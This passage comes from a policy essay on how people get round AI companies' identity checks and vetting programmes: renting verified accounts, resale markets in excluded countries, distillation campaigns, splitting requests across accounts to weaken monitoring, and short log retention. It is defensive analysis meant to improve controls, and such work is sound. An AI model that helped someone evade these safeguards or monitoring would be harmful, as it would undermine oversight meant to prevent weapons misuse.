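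The table applies a range of prices to the three kinds of evader. The excluded programmer sends 30 requests a day for a year and loses each account after 667 requests. That figure is probably too low, since ordinary use attracts less attention than distillation.

| Price per identity | Where the price comes from | Distillers, 24,000 accounts | Excluded programmer, 17 accounts | One session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
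| $0.10 | Code for a British phone number | $2,400 | $1.70 | $0.10 |
| $30 | Worldcoin registration | $720,000 | $510 | $30 |
| $50 | Cheapest account in an Indonesian's name | $1.2 million | $850 | $50 |
| $340 | Dearest account in an Indonesian's name | $8.2 million | $5,780 | $340 |
| $1,500 | Invented minimum for an employee of a vetted firm | $36 million | $25,500 | $1,500 |

The figure of 667 exchanges per account is an average, not a measured lifetime, and some accounts may have had plenty of use left when Anthropic closed them. The operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, according to figures in The Standard (2026). Because the operators were different, this doesn't show that bans became slower after the ID checks began, but it gives no sign that they became faster.

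For a company that builds large models, $720,000 is a small cost. CNAS says today's largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the identities would add less than 1% to the cost of a $100 million run. CNAS also cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $30 each, the identities would have cost between $1.80 and $4.80 per million tokens. Even the most expensive Indonesian accounts would have raised that to only $20 to $54.

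Recruiting 24,000 lenders would be the harder part, since it would take about 17 operations the size of Idena's largest. This difficulty is the best reason to think that a universal ID check, with one account per person, would hinder large campaigns.

A distiller with a narrower aim would need far fewer people. At the average rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would take about 225 accounts and cost $6,750. CNAS reports that Google found a single campaign of just over 100,000 prompts that tried to extract a model's reasoning. A campaign of that size would take about 150 accounts. One busy recruiter could probably find that many lenders in a few weeks.

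The excluded programmer is the most sensitive to price. At $340 per identity, someone who kept losing accounts would probably either give up or, more likely, turn to a transfer station that spreads the cost over many customers. Anyone preparing a serious attack could afford any price in the last column, so their access depends on whether they can find a seller.

### Thick and thin markets

Economists call a market thick when it has many buyers and sellers, and thin when it has few. The market in ordinary AI accounts is thick because AI companies exclude whole countries, where most people who want access have harmless reasons. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and that another operator listed the cost of bans among its ordinary expenses. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3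 млрд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, put Anthropic's income from buyers of unofficial access at up to $2.3 billion. Anthropic therefore has some financial reason to tolerate the trade, as the large crypto exchange had with its nested client, but it also has a reason to keep competitors out.

Someone looking for one dangerous answer benefits from an account market that others have already built. When that market has many buyers and sellers, buyers can compare prices and ask others whether a seller is honest. Brokers can also afford to recruit identity lenders before anyone has ordered an account.

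New exclusions may expand the market for rented identities. About a month after Tech Times UK relayed Russian passport holders' complaints about lost accounts, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) described a Russian trade in verifying accounts with the documents of citizens of other former Soviet states. The evidence is weak because Life.ru relied on a Telegram channel, and the trade may have begun before the complaints. But if nationality does affect who passes the check, the lending condition would predict demand for other people's passports.

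AI companies could therefore make dangerous access harder by letting more harmless people in. Brokers would lose many of their customers, and some would close. Companies would have to weigh this benefit against their other reasons for excluding a country, such as keeping their models from foreign competitors and armies.

The market for rented access should be much thinner for a small vetted programme than for ordinary accounts. Suppose the programme has 3,000 approved users, 1% of whom would lend their access for money, and ten outsiders want to rent it. The 30 lenders can't advertise without alerting their employers, and the ten renters don't know who the lenders are. If ten undercover investigators also make enquiries, half of all approaches will come from investigators. An employee who would lose $75,000 in wages if caught would then face an expected cost of $37,500 for saying yes. The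 same ten investigators among 10,000 buyers of ordinary accounts would add only about $75 to the expected cost of dealing with a stranger, assuming the same potential loss.

Some trade still happens in thin markets. John Kurrle rented out a top secret clearance, and the group that reached Mythos Preview did not need a market because one of its members already had access. A thin market protects better against a lone attacker than against a state, because a foreign intelligence service can spend a year looking for one suitable employee.

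The market for access to a vetted programme may also grow as the programme rejects more honest professionals, because brokers could serve them as customers. An honest penetration tester who fails the vetting, for example, has a good reason to borrow a colleague's account.

### Professionals as lenders

A biologist who lost a biosafety certificate might also lose their career, so brokers should find far fewer people willing to lend their identities among approved users than among labourers and villagers.

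A professional could also help without thinking of it as lending access. Suppose someone posing as a researcher at another university emails a virologist a question, and the virologist asks the model and sends back the answer. The virologist would see no risk of punishment and charge nothing. Such favours are common in scientific work, so an AI company could hardly forbid them.

The virologist would at least read the question, however. A bank mule learns nothing from the money about the crime behind it, and someone who lends out a password never sees the requests made with it. An expert who types in somebody else's question can recognise that it is dangerous, and may do so better than any automatic filter. Measures that prevent experts from handing over their logins, such as physical keys and controlled devices, help even if they can't stop experts from typing in questions as a favour, because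 they keep an expert between the outsider and the model.

### What an AI company can see

An AI company can read requests before it answers them, whereas a phone company does not normally read the messages sent from a SIM card it has sold. CNAS divides the evidence available to an AI company into the prompts, the identity on the account, the network the request came from and the pattern of use over time. A rented identity falsifies the account identity, and a good proxy service can disguise the network and the pattern of use, but the prompts have to reach the company intact. If a request is dangerous no matter who sends it, the company can refuse it without knowing anything about the sender.

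This advantage is smallest for grey-zone questions, where identity matters most. By definition, their wording doesn't show whether they are dangerous, which is why Wybitul wants to know who is asking. Reading the requests can still reveal a mismatch with the account's approved use. If an account approved for testing power grids starts asking about biological viruses, the company has a reason to call the customer.

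An evader can make reading users' requests less useful by spreading a project over several accounts or companies. Ten rented accounts at $30 each would cost $300. CNAS recommends that AI and cloud companies share coded signals of suspicious activity to reveal patterns across companies, but uncertainty over antitrust and privacy law slows this sharing. Amazon guarantees its cloud customers that it doesn't share their requests with the companies that made the models, so Anthropic may never see requests to Claude that arrive through Amazon.

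Investigations are limited by how long a company keeps its records. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models, including Claude Mythos. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing. If police learn of an attack six months after the attacker asked for help, they may be able to find the name on the account but no record of what the attacker asked.

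Access to models that design proteins or genomes is harder to control than access to chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model. But anyone can download many of these models without an account, and identity checks can't restrict their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about 14% of all the highest-performing tools. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

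### Answers that a company cannot take back

Banks could deter mules by taking stolen money back from them, but an AI company that closes a rented account can't recover the answers.

Late detection still has some value against distillers, who need millions of answers and will want more when a better model appears. It helps against someone who needed one answer only if that person has more to do before an attack. Someone with a recipe for a pathogen, for example, still has to make it, and companies that make DNA can screen what their customers order. The time between the answer and the attack may be long enough for police to act, but only if somebody notices the question while the logs still exist.

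### What a check still achieves

Even with a rental market, an ID check should stop many people who would misuse a model on impulse, because they would lose interest if they had to find a broker, pay a stranger and wait. This is the most plausible benefit of the checks, but also one of the least documented, since nobody has counted the people who gave up.

The checks also catch many crude frauds. Antipov reports that Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, analysed more than 27 million selfies that its systems had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. These came from companies in many industries, and 76.5% of the attempts did not involve AI-generated images. A willing lender's selfie is genuine, so it would not be among those rejected. In September, Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks after they are complete, but nobody outside the companies knows whether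 Anthropic uses it or how well it detects lenders.

Bans become more effective when each new account needs a new person. CNAS describes networks that replace a disabled account immediately. A broker with spare accounts could still do that until they ran out, but would then have to recruit more people. If a company banned 1,000 rented accounts in a day and a broker could verify 50 people a day, replacing them would take 20 days. The brokers in Guiyang, where one claimed that several hundred people came every day to open SIM cards, might do it in less than a week. The advantage disappears if some accounts never face the check, because the broker will use those instead.

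A lent account also gives investigators someone to question. Kirk points out that tracing an attack to its source is far harder when criminals use stolen access. A lender has at least met or exchanged messages with a broker, and may have a payment record. But a villager who accepted cash from a stranger may know nothing useful, and police in one country may not be able to question a lender in another. A vetted firm whose employee lent an account should be a much better lead.

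These benefits are probably worth more than $2 per user. But they depend on the AI company limiting the extra freedom it gives verified users, so that a rented account does not become dangerous.

### The danger of trusting verified users

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and its ordinary safeguards stop 95 of them. The company then opens a programme for verified users, with looser safeguards that stop only half of harmful attempts. If 20 of the 100 people rent a verified account, 10 of them will succeed, along with 4 of the 80 who remain outside. Successful misuse nearly triples, from 5 cases to 14, even though the identity check keeps out 80 of the 100 people.

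With these invented numbers, the programme increases misuse even if only one person rents an account. Wybitul argues that verification need not reduce safety if companies use it only to unlock requests they would otherwise refuse, but that is true only if practically nobody lends their account.

Stricter default refusals could offset misuse through rented accounts. If the company also tightened its safeguards to stop 99% of unverified attempts, total misuse would fall as long as no more than eight of the 100 people rented a verified account. Adopting both of Wybitul's proposals, answering more questions from verified users and fewer from everyone else, is therefore much safer than adopting only the first. A company under commercial pressure may prefer to adopt only the first, because it pleases customers.

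Two biosecurity projects take another approach and close the most dangerous requests to everyone or nearly everyone. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, recommends giving verified scientists access to some sensitive material under their institution's oversight. It would withhold the most dangerous category from practically everybody and keep limits on certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. *BioFirewall* (2026) builds a similar rule into software that screens genome designs, so that no level of access unlocks a design in the worst category. Under such a rule, a rented identity gives no advantage for the requests that could do the most harm.

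Neither project has yet tested whether vetting works. *BioFirewall* lets developers connect an identity service but doesn't include one, and *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically deployed institutional verification for AI biosecurity. The evidence on account rental suggests that developers should decide which requests to refuse even from approved users before building the vetting, and should assume that a few approved accounts will end up with the wrong people.

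### Predictions to the end of 2027

The predictions in the table are for 31 December 2027. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely that prediction is to come true.

| Control | Prediction | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | The Cambridge index lists a code for an OpenAI account at under $1 in at least one country | 95% | A year of daily prices |
| Excluding countries and foreign owners | Resellers in China still openly offer Claude below the official price | 95% | Observed prices and rapid replacement of banned accounts |
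| Approval of resellers | A researcher or journalist has shown that an unapproved service still supplies OpenAI's models | 90% | The size of the trade, and operators beyond the reach of US police |
| Selective ID checks | An AI company has reported a distillation campaign that began in 2027 and used at least 10,000 accounts | 70% | The campaigns of 2026 |
| ID and selfie checks | A researcher or journalist has bought a working AI account verified by another person, for under $150 | 75% | Asking prices for Indonesians' accounts, Worldcoin resales |
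| ID checks on everyone who claims free credit | If Anthropic or a large cloud company introduces these, the cheapest genuine resold access at least doubles in price within six months | 60% | Arithmetic on one seller's prices |
| Unannounced face checks | If an AI company tries these on accounts it suspects of resale and publishes the results, more than half fail or don't respond | 80% | Idena's pools, couriers' arrangements, theory |
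| Punishing lenders | US prosecutors have charged someone with lending their own verified AI account | 30% | Cases against Americans who lent names to North Korean workers |
| Vetting of individuals | A credible report describes the sale or rental of an account in Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | 55% | Low entry requirements, rental of ordinary accounts |
| Vetting of organisations | Nobody has published a successful test purchase of Red Team Access or Daybreak Red for under $1,000 | 90% | Thin-market reasoning and professionals' potential losses |
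| Vetting of organisations | Another case has become public in which an insider shared a restricted model with outsiders | 65% | Mythos Preview, Kurrle, large numbers of users |
| Safeguards that stay on | Anthropic's cyber tiers still leave its biology safeguards in place | 90% | Current rules and 2026 biosecurity proposals |

The first three predictions have the best evidence because each is mostly a forecast that an existing trade will continue. They would fail if AI companies stopped accepting cheap phone numbers, opened their services to China or persuaded the Chinese government to act against resellers. None of these seems likely within a year.

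The prediction about ID and selfie checks is a better test of whether experience in other markets carries over to AI. It could fail because nobody tries to buy an account, or because nobody who tries will admit it. But if several researchers tried and consistently received forged or dead accounts, that would be good evidence that ID checks are harder to evade by rental than experience in crypto suggests.

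The figure for prosecutions is low because of both the law and prosecutors' priorities. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and CNAS notes that the Commerce Department does not treat an AI model's answers as controlled items. Prosecutors could instead use ordinary fraud and computer-crime laws, as they have against people who helped North Korean workers. But they would probably start with brokers, and most people who lend ordinary accounts seem to live outside the United States.

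The two predictions about vetted organisations differ because outsiders may get access without buying it. If test purchases succeeded at under $1,000, the argument about thin markets would be wrong, and companies should stop relying on professional vetting to justify looser safeguards. A new case of an insider sharing access would be less surprising, and would be useful mainly for showing how long the sharing lasted and who noticed it.

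Little that we could observe by the end of 2027 would settle how well these controls work against someone who rents an account to ask one dangerous question. There is perhaps a 10% chance that a court file or company report will by then describe such a person getting help with a biological or chemical weapon. The absence of such a report would be only slight evidence that the controls worked, because a single session on a rented account is easy to miss.
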